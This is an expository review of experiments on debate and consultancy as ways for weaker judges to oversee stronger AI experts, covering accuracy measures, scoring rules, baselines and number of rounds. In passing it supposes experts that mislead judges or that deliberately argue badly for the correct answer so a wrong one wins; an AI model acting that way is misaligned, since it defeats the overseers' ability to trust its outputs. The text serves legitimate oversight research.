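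The sessions in Michael and colleagues' experiment were not independent. Some questions had several debates, most stories supplied several questions, and the participants changed during the months of data collection. In their main test, which treated every session as independent, debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy was significant (p = 0.04). Verdicts on the same question varied about as much as verdicts in general, which suggests that the choice of question did not settle the outcome. Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences in skill between judges, and the advantage remained significant (p = 0.0487). The model did not account for differences between questions or stories, and a result so close to the threshold might not have survived if it had. The experiment makes an advantage for debate likely, but its size is uncertain.

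Repeated verdicts can also be combined into a vote, whose accuracy can differ from the average accuracy of the individual verdicts. If exactly two of three judges are right on each question, average accuracy is 67% and the accuracy of the majority is 100%. In the human debates of Khan and colleagues, individual judgements were right 88% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 95% to 98% of the time. Each judge had read a newly generated debate, so the vote may have corrected for weak debating as well as careless judging. An individual score from one experiment is therefore not comparable with a voting score from another.

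### The share of the gap recovered

An accuracy of 76% is impressive if the judge would score 48% alone and less so if the judge would score 74%. To put a score in context, Khan and colleagues use a measure that places it between two reference points, the judge's accuracy without help and the same judge's accuracy with the whole text:

share recovered = (protocol − unaided) / (full access − unaided).

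The model judges scored 48% unaided, 75.6% after debate and 92.5% when they could read the story. Debate therefore recovered 27.6 of the 44.5 percentage points between the unaided score and the score with the story, or 62% of the gap. Judges scored 54% after consultancy, which recovered 13% of the gap. On the larger set of 400 questions, debate again recovered about 60%.

The measure allows comparisons between judges of different ability, but it can fall even when the protocol has not become worse. Khan and colleagues found that the share recovered by consultancy shrank as the judge model became stronger. Stronger judges did much better with the full text but hardly any better after consultancy, so the same small gain was a smaller share of a larger gap.

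Errors in the reference points also change the share of the gap that debate recovers. Human judges in the same study scored 60% unaided and 88% after debate. Nobody measured their accuracy with the story, but the readers who checked QuALITY scored 89% on its hard questions. With 89% as the upper reference point, debate recovered 97% of the gap. Khan and colleagues expected the judges' true accuracy with the story to be higher, since they had kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly. If it were 95%, the share would drop to 80%. When the gap is only a few points, sampling error alone can push the share below zero or above 100%. If the judge and experts see the same material, there is no full-access condition to supply the upper reference point.

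### What a forced selection leaves out

A judge who is 51% sure of an answer and a judge who is 99% sure both score 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. To preserve the difference, the experimenter has to collect probabilities. Khan and colleagues had human judges enter probabilities from 5% to 95% in steps of five points. The judges could not enter 50%, so each probability also showed which answer they favored. For GPT-4-Turbo, Khan and colleagues used the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A and B as its next output.

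Two common scores use the probability *p* that the judge gave to the correct answer. The log score is log₂ *p*, which is 0 for a judge who was certain and right and −1 for one who stayed at 50%. The Brier score for two answers is (1 − *p*)², which is 0 for a judge who was certain and right, 0.25 at 50%, and 1 for a judge who was certain and wrong.

| Confidence in the selected answer | Selection | Counts towards accuracy as | Log score | Brier score |
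|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | Right | 1 | −0.97 | 0.24 |
| 99% | Right | 1 | −0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 51% | Wrong | 0 | −1.03 | 0.26 |
| 99% | Wrong | 0 | −6.64 | 0.98 |

Both scores are strictly proper, which means that judges get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. If a judge believes an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, reporting 70% gives an expected log score of 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 = −0.88. Reporting 99% gives −2.00, because the large penalty if the answer is wrong outweighs the small gain if it is correct. Michael and colleagues prove the general case by showing that the expected loss from any misreport equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the judge's belief and the report, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Accuracy gives judges no incentive to report their true belief, since they expect to be right 70% of the time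 whichever number they report.

The log score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that judges whose accuracy is well above chance can still score worse than someone who always answers 50%. In the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues, judges were right 74% of the time, but their average score was −1.24. Someone who answered 50% at once and stopped would have scored −1. The published average includes a penalty for length, but that accounts for at most about 0.2, so these judges would have scored slightly below −1 even without it. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89.

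A proper score works as an incentive only if people understand it. Khan and colleagues at first showed trainees a quadratic score, a relative of the Brier score, and many concluded that they could maximise it by always being as confident as possible. The experimenters then removed the score, told the judges to aim for accurate confidence, and had them play a calibration game for an hour or two.

### Calibration and rejected verdicts

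Judges are well calibrated if they are right on 70% of the questions where they report 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The expected calibration error measures how far they are from this. To compute it, the experimenter sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts. If 60 verdicts have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 88%, and 40 have an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 70%, the error is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.082.

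Michael and colleagues, using bins ten points wide, measured an error of 0.11 in human debate and 0.17 in human consultancy. Some of the difference may come from sample size, since there were 154 debate sessions and 96 consultancy sessions. Chance deviations in bins with little data tend to increase the measured error, because gaps in either direction count as error, and this effect is usually larger in a smaller sample.

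A judge can be perfectly calibrated but useless, for example by reporting 50% on every question. When Michael and colleagues included the probabilities that judges gave during the sessions, debates between copies of GPT-4 had the lowest calibration error of their four conditions, apparently because judges so often stayed between 50% and 60%. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge who is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.09, while one who is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has 0.24, though both are perfectly calibrated. Khan and colleagues cite lower Brier scores as evidence that people were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, but people were also more accurate in debate, which alone would have lowered the scores.

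Experimenters can also use confidence to decide which verdicts to discard. For debates without judge interaction, Khan and colleagues rejected human verdicts with confidence below 75%. This kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on them was 94%. Accuracy on the full set was about 88%, so the rejected verdicts were still right about 77% of the time. Anyone who applies such a rule needs another way to answer the other 35% of the questions, which are probably the ones where help was most needed.

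Gradually raising the threshold gives a curve of accuracy against the share of questions kept. The curve depends only on how the judge ranks the verdicts, so it can be excellent even if the judge's confidence is uniformly too low. Two protocols should be compared at the same share kept rather than at the same threshold, since 75% confidence may be common in one and rare in the other. In the human trials, debate was more accurate than consultancy at every threshold Khan and colleagues set. The same was true when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. GPT-4-Turbo was most overconfident in consultancy, where even its most confident verdicts were not especially accurate.

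## Choosing what to compare debate with

A judge accuracy of 78% can count for or against debate, depending on which protocol it comes from and how accurate judges were under the other. Michael and colleagues measured 78% when people judged debates between copies of GPT-4, slightly below the 80% they measured for consultancy with the same model. Khan and colleagues measured 78% for consultancy with GPT-4-Turbo, and their judges scored 88% after debate.

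Experimenters have compared debate with a single expert on an assigned side, a single expert who chooses a side, two experts who never see each other's arguments, and the judge working alone. Debate can beat one of these and lose to another on the same questions.

### Assigned consultancy as a worst case

Michael and colleagues designed assigned consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In both, a person deals with a single expert whose answers they cannot check. Training on that person's ratings may teach a model to mislead them, for instance by telling them what they want to hear. Nobody knows how often a future model would do this, so assigned consultancy makes the expert defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a real model may be right more than half the time. The even split also means that the judge starts,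 as in debate, with each answer equally likely to be correct.

The table shows the results of the two experiments that established the comparison. All the questions came from QuALITY, and the judges could not read the stories.

| Experiment | Experts | Judges | Debate | Assigned consultancy | Direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not run |
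| Michael and colleagues (2023) | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not run |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Both groups tried to give judges the same amount to read under each protocol. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's limits to 1,500 characters per round, including 500 of quotations. Khan and colleagues allowed a consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150. In the experiment with human experts, where judges decided when to stop, debates were 68% as long as consultancies, so debate's ten-point lead did not come from judges reading more.

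Other conditions differed more between debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues developed their consultancy protocol only in June 2023, four months after they had begun collecting debates, and the group of participants changed in the meantime. In the standard debates of Khan and colleagues, judges only read, whereas in consultancy they also asked questions. Moving from consultancy to debate therefore adds an opponent but removes the judge's questions. Letting judges ask questions in debate did not improve accuracy, but questions may have a different effect when there is no opponent to correct the answers.

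Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, found signs of such an effect in a small experiment with 100 school mathematics problems. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and some of the experts had a calculator that the judge lacked. The researchers measured how much better an expert scored by arguing for the true answer than for the false one, and used this advantage in place of judge accuracy. The advantage was smaller when the judge questioned a consultant than when it answered alone or read a single argument without asking questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation gave the expert more opportunity to manipulate the judge. A weak judge may thus be better off with no help than with a consultant, and in that case debate could beat consultancy without helping the judge.

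Assigned consultancy is a worst case only if the expert can argue well for a wrong answer, and GPT-4 could not. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one. Dishonest human consultants, however, deceived judges 40% of the time. GPT-4's weakness at defending wrong answers helps explain why debate has no advantage in the second row of the table.

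The broadest evidence comes from 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on all nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues put limited weight on this result because they consider a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time a weak baseline.

### A judge who trusts the expert

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the objection more fully. In debate the judge always hears an argument for the correct answer, while in assigned consultancy the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer on half the questions. We should therefore expect debate to win, and the result is little evidence about whether debate is better than other ways of using two experts.

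The even split also penalizes trust. Suppose a judge believes any consultant 80% of the time, whatever the argument. In assigned consultancy this judge is right on 80% of the questions where the consultant defends the correct answer and on 20% of the others, which averages to 50%. Now let the consultant choose the answer, and suppose that it chooses correctly on 88% of questions, as Gemini Pro 1.5 did on Kenton and colleagues' tasks with a hidden article. The judge's accuracy becomes

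0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.728,

or about 73%. The judge is no better at assessing arguments than before. Accuracy rose by 23 points because the expert is now usually right.

The next table adds a judge who always believes the consultant and a more discerning one, who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. It assumes that each judge's acceptance rates stay the same when the consultant is free to choose.

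| Judge | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy, expert right on 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 80% of consultants at random | 50% | 73% |
| Always believes the consultant | 50% | 88% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 75% | 86% |

The discerning judge scores far above the credulous one in assigned consultancy but slightly below in open consultancy. In open consultancy the expert makes few mistakes, and although the discerning judge catches most of them, it loses slightly more accuracy by rejecting a tenth of the right answers than it gains by catching the mistakes. The people who questioned GPT-3.5 in the study by Recchia and colleagues would likewise have done better if they had always accepted its direct answers.

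Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use an extreme version of this to argue against judge accuracy as a measure. In their hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, the expert picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of their mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score highly there without any supervision. Its score depends entirely on the expert's honesty and competence, and a future model might not be honest.

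A trusting judge also limits how well assigned consultancy can do. If a judge accepts 90% of the answers that consultants defend, half of which are wrong, it must accept 80% of the wrong ones even if it accepts every right one, so its accuracy can be at most (100% + 20%)/2 = 60%. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, the GPT-4-Turbo judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Much of debate's 22-point lead with model judges may therefore come from the judge's deference, which does little damage when two experts disagree.

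Arnesen and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with their consultants 72% of the time. To make consultancy a stronger baseline, they fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, so that it would treat a consultant as equally likely to be right or wrong. Researchers comparing debate with assigned consultancy can at least report how often the judge agreed with the consultant. A rate far above 50% suggests that the judge ignored the even split between right and wrong consultants, perhaps because nobody made the split clear.

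### Letting the expert choose

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) proposed training an expert that chooses which answer to argue for, and using this protocol in experiments instead of assigned consultancy. The judge estimates the probability that the expert's answer is right, and this estimate is the expert's reward. After training, the user takes the expert's answer without consulting the judge.

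The scheme is supposed to work even if the expert would prefer to mislead people. If judges find true answers more convincing, the expert gets more reward for choosing them, so training makes it choose them more often. Roger argues that this could sometimes work better than debate, because training averages out the judge's random errors.

In a numerical version of one of his examples, suppose a judge rates arguments for the correct answer at 51 out of 100 on average and arguments for the wrong answer at 50, with a random error of about 20 points on each rating. A debate compares two of these ratings, so the correct side wins only about 51% of the time. An expert that has learned which side earns more on average would choose the correct answer every time. This assumes that the errors are independent, that the expert cannot predict them, and that hearing both arguments together doesn't change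 how convincing either one is. The expert would also need several thousand ratings to detect a difference of one point.

Open consultancy may also help on problems that require a long calculation, because an expert that can choose its side after working through the problem has a reason to do the work properly. A debater with an assigned side may find halfway through an honest calculation that the work supports its opponent. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY if the expert were trained with reinforcement learning, and a 50% probability of a similar win on GPQA's science questions.

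A comment on Roger's post objected to his assumption that true answers are more convincing. A non-expert may find a single argument that the square root of 3 is rational as plausible as one that it is irrational, but has a better chance of telling which is right if an opponent can point to the flawed step. How convincing an argument is thus depends on the protocol, and the truth might have an advantage in debate but none in consultancy. On questions where the false answer is more convincing, an expert that wanted to mislead the user would choose it every time, whereas with random assignment the judge would still get the right answer on some of them. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better for very capable systems, but thought that only experiments could show when this begins to matter.

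One of the researchers behind the original consultancy experiments also replied, defending the even split as a research tool, not a way of getting answers in practice. If a consultant is known to be right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring, which leaves little room to detect any benefit from supervision. Starting both protocols at 50% makes their final accuracies directly comparable. The researcher argued that a fair test of open consultancy would compare it with a form of debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers improving debate, but not for those who want to know the best way to use an untrustworthy expert.

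Open consultancy also gives a small sample of cases in which the expert argues for the wrong answer. With 128 questions and an expert who is right on 88% of them, there are only about 15 such cases. Assigned consultancy provides 128 if each question is run twice, once for each answer.

### What open consultancy does to debate's lead

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without training the expert. They reused the consultancies they had already run, keeping those in which the assigned answer was the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. The model's direct answers were right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. They compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one expert defends the answer it would choose and the other has to oppose it.

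Debate lost its general advantage over consultancy when the open versions of the two protocols were compared. On tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols, and weaker judges did better in consultancy. Open debate made it easier for judges to notice when the expert had chosen a wrong answer, but average accuracy hides this benefit because the expert was usually right.

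In an online discussion of the paper, Roger objected that its protocol was not the one he had proposed. Kenton and colleagues took the judge's verdict as the answer, while he would train the expert to be convincing and then trust the answer it chose. Kenton and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure the feedback an expert would receive in training, which is the judge's verdict. Their results therefore don't show whether an expert trained in open consultancy would learn to choose the truth or whichever answer is easiest to defend.

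In 2026, Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main comparison. The expert defended its own solution either alone or in the proposer-critic format, and the judge could see the whole problem in both cases. Elasky and colleagues measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect verdicts, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly.

| Task | Expert | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
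|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checks the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. They treat this as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings.

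These gains are more convincing than gains over assigned consultancy, because the lone expert never had to defend an answer it disbelieved. But they come from a different kind of debate, in which the critic is allowed to agree with the solution. Such a critic is more like an independent reviewer than an advocate, so the results show the value of a second opinion rather than the value of assigning two experts to opposite sides.

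Open consultancy is also closer to how people use AI models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes oversight of deployed models as a form of consultancy, since one person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. In ordinary use the model chooses that answer, as in open consultancy. A developer who wants to know whether debate would improve on this arrangement should therefore compare debate with open consultancy.

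### Two arguments without a rebuttal

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears both sides, and each side can respond to the other. The comparisons above do not separate these two differences. In 2024 Arnesen and colleagues separated them with two new forms of consultancy. The experts were versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to persuade the judge, and the questions again came from QuALITY's hard subset. Each expert spoke twice, and the judge asked no questions.

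In single consultancy, the usual form, one expert argues for one assigned answer. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses two separate consultancies on the same question, one for each answer, and the experimenter averages the probabilities. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 70% chance after hearing the case for A, and answer B an 80% chance after hearing the case for B. Single consultancy would count one success and one failure, because the judge believed both experts. The second judgment leaves A a 20% chance, so A's average is (70% + 20%)/2 = 45%, and B wins. Averaging cancels out the judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking and leaves the difference in how convincing the two cases were.

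In double consultancy, the judge reads both experts' speeches in one transcript, as in a debate, but neither expert sees the other's speeches. The next table gives judge accuracy for each protocol. Arnesen and colleagues counted a question as easy if an early version of their debate model chose the correct answer to defend, as it did for 66% of questions.

| Protocol | All questions | Easy | Hard |
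|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Judge accuracy is nine points higher overall with debate than with single consultancy, but it is also seven points higher with double consultancy, where the judge hears a consultant for each side and neither rebuts the other. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that hearing both sides matters more than refutation, either because their debaters failed to refute each other properly or because the judge made no use of the refutations. The seven-point gain from double consultancy supports the objection that single consultancy is a weak baseline for debate.

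Debate leads single consultancy by nine points on both easy and hard questions, but it leads double consultancy by only 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. Replies may plausibly help most where the two opening cases are hard to tell apart. The evidence for this is thin, because the test set had only 433 questions, about 147 of them hard, and a difference of a few points could arise by chance.

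Double consultancy also doesn't fully isolate the effect of refutation. Arnesen and colleagues trained one model to win debates and another to win single consultancies, then used the consultancy model in all three forms of consultancy. The debate model learned to quote more from the story and the consultancy model to quote less, so debate's remaining lead may come from better evidence instead of better replies. To measure refutation alone, an experimenter could use the same prompted model throughout and change only whether it sees the opponent's speeches.

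### The judge alone and the judge with the text

Comparing debate with direct answering shows whether the experts helped the judge at all. Comparing it with assigned consultancy can't show this, because a bad consultant may make the judge less accurate. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, debate beat consultancy throughout but gave little or no gain over direct answering on text tasks without a hidden article. On questions with images, debate clearly beat consultancy but did not differ significantly from direct answering (p = 0.11).

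Kenton and colleagues also gave judges the full article where there was one. Every judge did best in this condition, including Gemma 7B, the weakest. A judge with access to the source should therefore read it instead of relying on experts to quote from it. Full access mainly shows how much accuracy the protocol loses, and it is a realistic alternative only when the source is short enough for the judge to read. Kenton and colleagues write that strong evidence for debate would be a clear improvement over direct answering, or even a score as high as full access. They thought the overall results showed neither, although debate beat direct answering on tasks with a hidden article.

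That success is limited because a judge who answers alone about an unseen story has almost nothing to go on, so nearly any accurate information about it could help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore consider direct answering another weak comparison when there is an information gap. In the invented case of the pilot Ines, a judge might choose correctly after reading only the passage about the missing ration pack. An experimenter could test this by showing some judges the quotations from a debate without the experts' commentary. If those judges did as well as judges who read the whole debate, the experts would have helped by finding evidence, not by arguing about it.

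Judges' access to the text may affect whether debate helps them. In 2022 experiments reviewed by Arnesen and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues let judges read QuALITY stories for a limited time instead of hiding the stories completely. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve accuracy. These debates were also shorter and less interactive than those of Michael and colleagues, so access to the story may not be the only reason for the different results.

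Direct answering is harder to interpret when there are no answer options. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles used by Elasky and colleagues. As a judge, it only had to decide whether a finished solution was correct, and random guessing would be right half the time. The two scores measure different tasks, so Elasky and colleagues regard the simplest comparison as a judge who sees the problem and the proposed solution but no argument for or against it.

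An experimenter can ask each judge for an answer before and after the session, as Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues did, instead of using a separate group without experts. The experimenter can then compare protocols by final accuracy or by improvement, and the choice can matter considerably. Among Rahman and colleagues' human judges, debate led consultancy by 10.1 points in final accuracy and 8.3 points in improvement. Among Carro and colleagues' human judges, debate led by about 9 points in final accuracy and about 19 in improvement. The lead in improvement was larger because the debate group's initial accuracy was much lower than the consultancy group's.

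Neither calculation is always the right one. A starting score that is low by chance exaggerates the improvement. Judges who answer before the protocol begins may also be reluctant to change their minds, which would hide some of the protocol's benefit. Random assignment to protocols and larger groups make the starting scores more similar, so the two calculations give nearly the same result.

### Reading the comparisons together

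Suppose an experimenter runs every condition on the same questions about hidden stories and gets these invented results.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 64% |
| Double consultancy | 76% |
| Debate | 79% |
| Open consultancy, judge's verdict | 81% |
| Accepting the expert's own choice | 85% |
| Judge reads the story | 92% |

Debate's 19-point lead over direct answering means that the judge learned something from the experts. Debate leads assigned consultancy by 15 points, but double consultancy leads it by 12, so at most three points come from letting the experts answer each other. Readers of a paper that reported only debate and assigned consultancy would not know this and could overestimate the support for adversarial argument.

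The last three rows are less favourable to debate. Someone who could read the story would do better to read it. Someone who couldn't, but had good reason to trust the expert, would do best to accept its answer. With debate, that person's accuracy would be six points lower, and they would also have to spend time reading the transcript.

The argument for debate in this case is that trust in the expert may be misplaced. If the expert chose wrong answers on more than 21% of questions, accepting its choice would be less accurate than debate. Debate assigns one expert to each answer, so its accuracy does not depend directly on which answer the model would choose, but it does depend on the expert with the correct answer making a real effort to win. As Roger points out, a model could deliberately argue badly for the correct answer so that the wrong one wins, and experiments with cooperative models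 don't measure how often that would happen.

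## Setting the number of rounds

When debate experts write their openings at the same time, they can't answer each other until the second round. Each further round gives them another chance to object and gives the judge more to read. In consultancy, each further round lets the judge ask another question. The number of rounds can therefore change the judge's accuracy under either protocol and the gap between the two.

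Most experimenters choose the number of rounds in advance and use it for every session. If debates ran for five rounds and consultancies for three, a difference in accuracy might come from how much the judge had read. A fixed number also prevents judges from stopping too soon, as some do when they can choose. It also lets an experimenter generate a transcript once and show it to several judges, whereas each judge who decides when to stop needs a separate session.

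### Three rounds and 900 words

Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because they thought this was the minimum for a reasonable exchange. An expert can make a case in the first round, criticise the opponent's case in the second, and defend its own in the third. Three rounds also leave two breaks in which a human judge can ask a question, a number they thought was about right.

The experimenters capped every transcript at 900 words over three rounds, allowing 150 words per round for each of two debaters or 300 for a single consultant. They asked debaters for about 100 words per argument and rejected anything outside 70 to 150, because some models overshot the target by as much as 70 words. GPT-4-Turbo kept close to 100, so a typical debate between two copies of it would be nearer 600 words than 900. A paper should therefore report how many words judges read under each protocol as well as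 the cap.

The length cap matters because model judges favour long arguments. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each argued at target lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words. Debaters with longer targets won more often before a GPT-4-Turbo judge. Without a cap, an experimenter who added a round could not tell whether the extra exchange or the extra text had changed the verdicts.

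Transcript length could also have explained debate's lead among human judges. Khan and colleagues set no word limits in their early trials with people. They later gave consultants twice the debaters' word limit, to test whether debate was winning because its transcripts were longer. Debate beat consultancy in every batch of questions that included both, before and after the change, and judges' accuracy with debate stayed between 86% and 92%. The batches used different questions and sometimes different models, so comparing them can't give the exact effect of length, but longer transcripts are unlikely to be the main reason for debate's lead.

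When the judge can't see the source text, the number of rounds limits how much of it the experts can reveal. Michael and colleagues allowed 500 characters of quotation per round, or 1.8% of the average story's 27,700 characters. Six rounds could reveal about 11% of the story, and 56 rounds could reveal all of it. By then the judge would know as much as the experts, and the experiment would no longer test whether debate helps a less-informed judge.

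### One or two turns with the story at hand

The earliest of these experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate, and one suspected cause was that the debates were short. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the whole story and whatever help their condition provided.

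The workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the extracts. Adding the written arguments gave no further benefit. The two writers had worked independently, so neither argument pointed out the other's weaknesses. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns to be useful.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired ten more writers to rebut the existing arguments, again with extracts. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. Control sessions supplied the same extracts without arguments.

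Judges could also abstain. At first the scoring made abstention worthwhile only for judges who were less than 60% sure, but judges were overconfident, so the experimenters raised the threshold to 75%. The table shows accuracy on the questions that judges answered, calculated from the published shares of correct and incorrect responses.

| What judges saw besides the story | Abstain below | After first turn | After second turn |
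|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts only | 60% | 81% | 81% |
| Extracts and arguments | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Extracts only | 75% | 82% | 83% |
| Extracts and arguments | 75% | 82% | 83% |

The second turn and the arguments each made almost no difference. Under the stricter threshold, judges abstained less often after the second turn, which raised the share of all questions they answered correctly from 60.6% to 64.7%. The share rose by nearly as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, among judges who saw only the extracts, so more evidence from the story could account for most of the first increase.

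These judges could search the story for the answer and couldn't ask questions, so their results are weak evidence against short debates in which the judges can't read the source.

Quotations do help when the judge can't see the story. Khan and colleagues tested debates in which the experts could submit only quotations, and GPT-4-Turbo judged these much more accurately than debates with the usual mixture of quotations and argument. An additional round may therefore help more if the experts use it to quote new passages than to comment further on old ones.

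### Up to six rounds with model judges

Khan and colleagues tested the widest range of lengths, running debates and consultancies of up to six rounds on 400 questions. The experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, with best-of-16 selection of arguments. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed high as the debates continued, but weaker judges got worse, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy declined significantly after the second round. If the limit of 150 words per argument applied throughout, a six-round debate could run to 1,800 words, so weaker judges may have had trouble with the length as well as the reasoning.

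Khan and colleagues infer that the expert with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on. But the copy of GPT-4-Turbo that chose among the sampled arguments rated the wrong side less likely to win in each successive round, and the right side more likely, which suggests the opposite. Both could be true if later rounds inform a strong judge and confuse a weak one. However, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge didn't rise with the number of rounds either, so the better ratings for the right side did not lead to more correct verdicts.

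Judge accuracy in consultancy, by contrast, rose with the number of rounds. Consultants became less persuasive in later rounds, especially when they argued for wrong answers. For example, if a judge accepted 95% of right answers and 88% of wrong ones in the first round, but 91% and 76% in the sixth, accuracy would rise from 53.5% to 57.5%. Khan and colleagues think that asking more questions made the judge less deferential.

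More rounds reduce debate's lead over consultancy, because judge accuracy rises in consultancy but stays level or falls in debate. An experimenter who reports the lead at three rounds should check whether it is similar at one and six.

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues repeated part of this test on a wider range of tasks. They cut debate and consultancy from three turns to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. Their debaters wrote simultaneously, so those in the one-turn debates never saw each other's arguments. A small benefit from replies could have gone undetected, because the difference between two unpaired accuracies near 75% has a standard error of about three points with 384 questions, the total for their three tasks with a hidden article.

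Elasky and colleagues reached a similar result in May 2026 with much newer models. They removed the rebuttals from their proposer-critic debates, so the judge saw only the proposed solution and the critic's opening response. On the three model pairings where a critic had improved the judge's verdicts, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of questions, so its accuracy could have differed by at most six points. On the other two pairings, the critic didn't help with or without rebuttals.

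These findings support using one critique when the aim is a single verdict from a prompted model. A second exchange requires more calls to the experts and gives the judge more to read, with no apparent benefit. The findings are weaker evidence about what experts could do with more rounds, because some of the models used later rounds to repeat themselves, which gives the judge little new information. In the debates between copies of GPT-4 run by Michael and colleagues, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, against 3% in human debates. Khan and colleagues found the same habit among GPT-4-Turbo debaters that lost while defending the right answer.

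Training may teach experts to use the later rounds. Kenton and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024. In 2026, a training study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that a third turn helped when the judge had been weakened. Elasky and colleagues limit their finding to verdicts at test time, since rebuttals might provide useful material for training even if they don't change the verdict.

People may also get more from a long debate than model judges do. Sixteen of the 21 human judges trained by Khan and colleagues answered a questionnaire partway through the project, and seven of them said more than three rounds would be useful. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round. Nobody then measured whether a fourth round would have made these judges more accurate, so their answers are a reason to test this on people instead of relying on the results from models.

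### Sessions that the judge ends

In the sessions of Michael and colleagues, which the judge could end after any round, the penalty for continuing was part of the judge's score:

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term is the log score. The second term makes another round worthwhile only if the judge expects it to raise the log score by more than 0.05.

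They chose a penalty of 0.05 per round by considering a judge who is 90% sure. If that confidence is accurate, the expected log score is −0.47. At 92% it would be −0.40, so a round that brought the judge there would add 0.07, which is more than the penalty. An undecided judge needs a larger change in confidence. At 50%, the expected log score is −1, and the judge would have to reach about 63% to offset the penalty for one round. The penalty therefore discourages judges from continuing a debate when they are learning very little from it.

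The next table compares the resources used with what judges gained. Michael and colleagues measured the gain in bits, as the change in log score from the judge's first probability to the last. A judge who moves from 50% to certainty in the correct answer gains one bit.

| Session | Average rounds | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 2.7 | 0.09 bits |
| Consultancy with a person | 4.0 | 0.01 bits |
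| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 3.8 | 0.00 bits |
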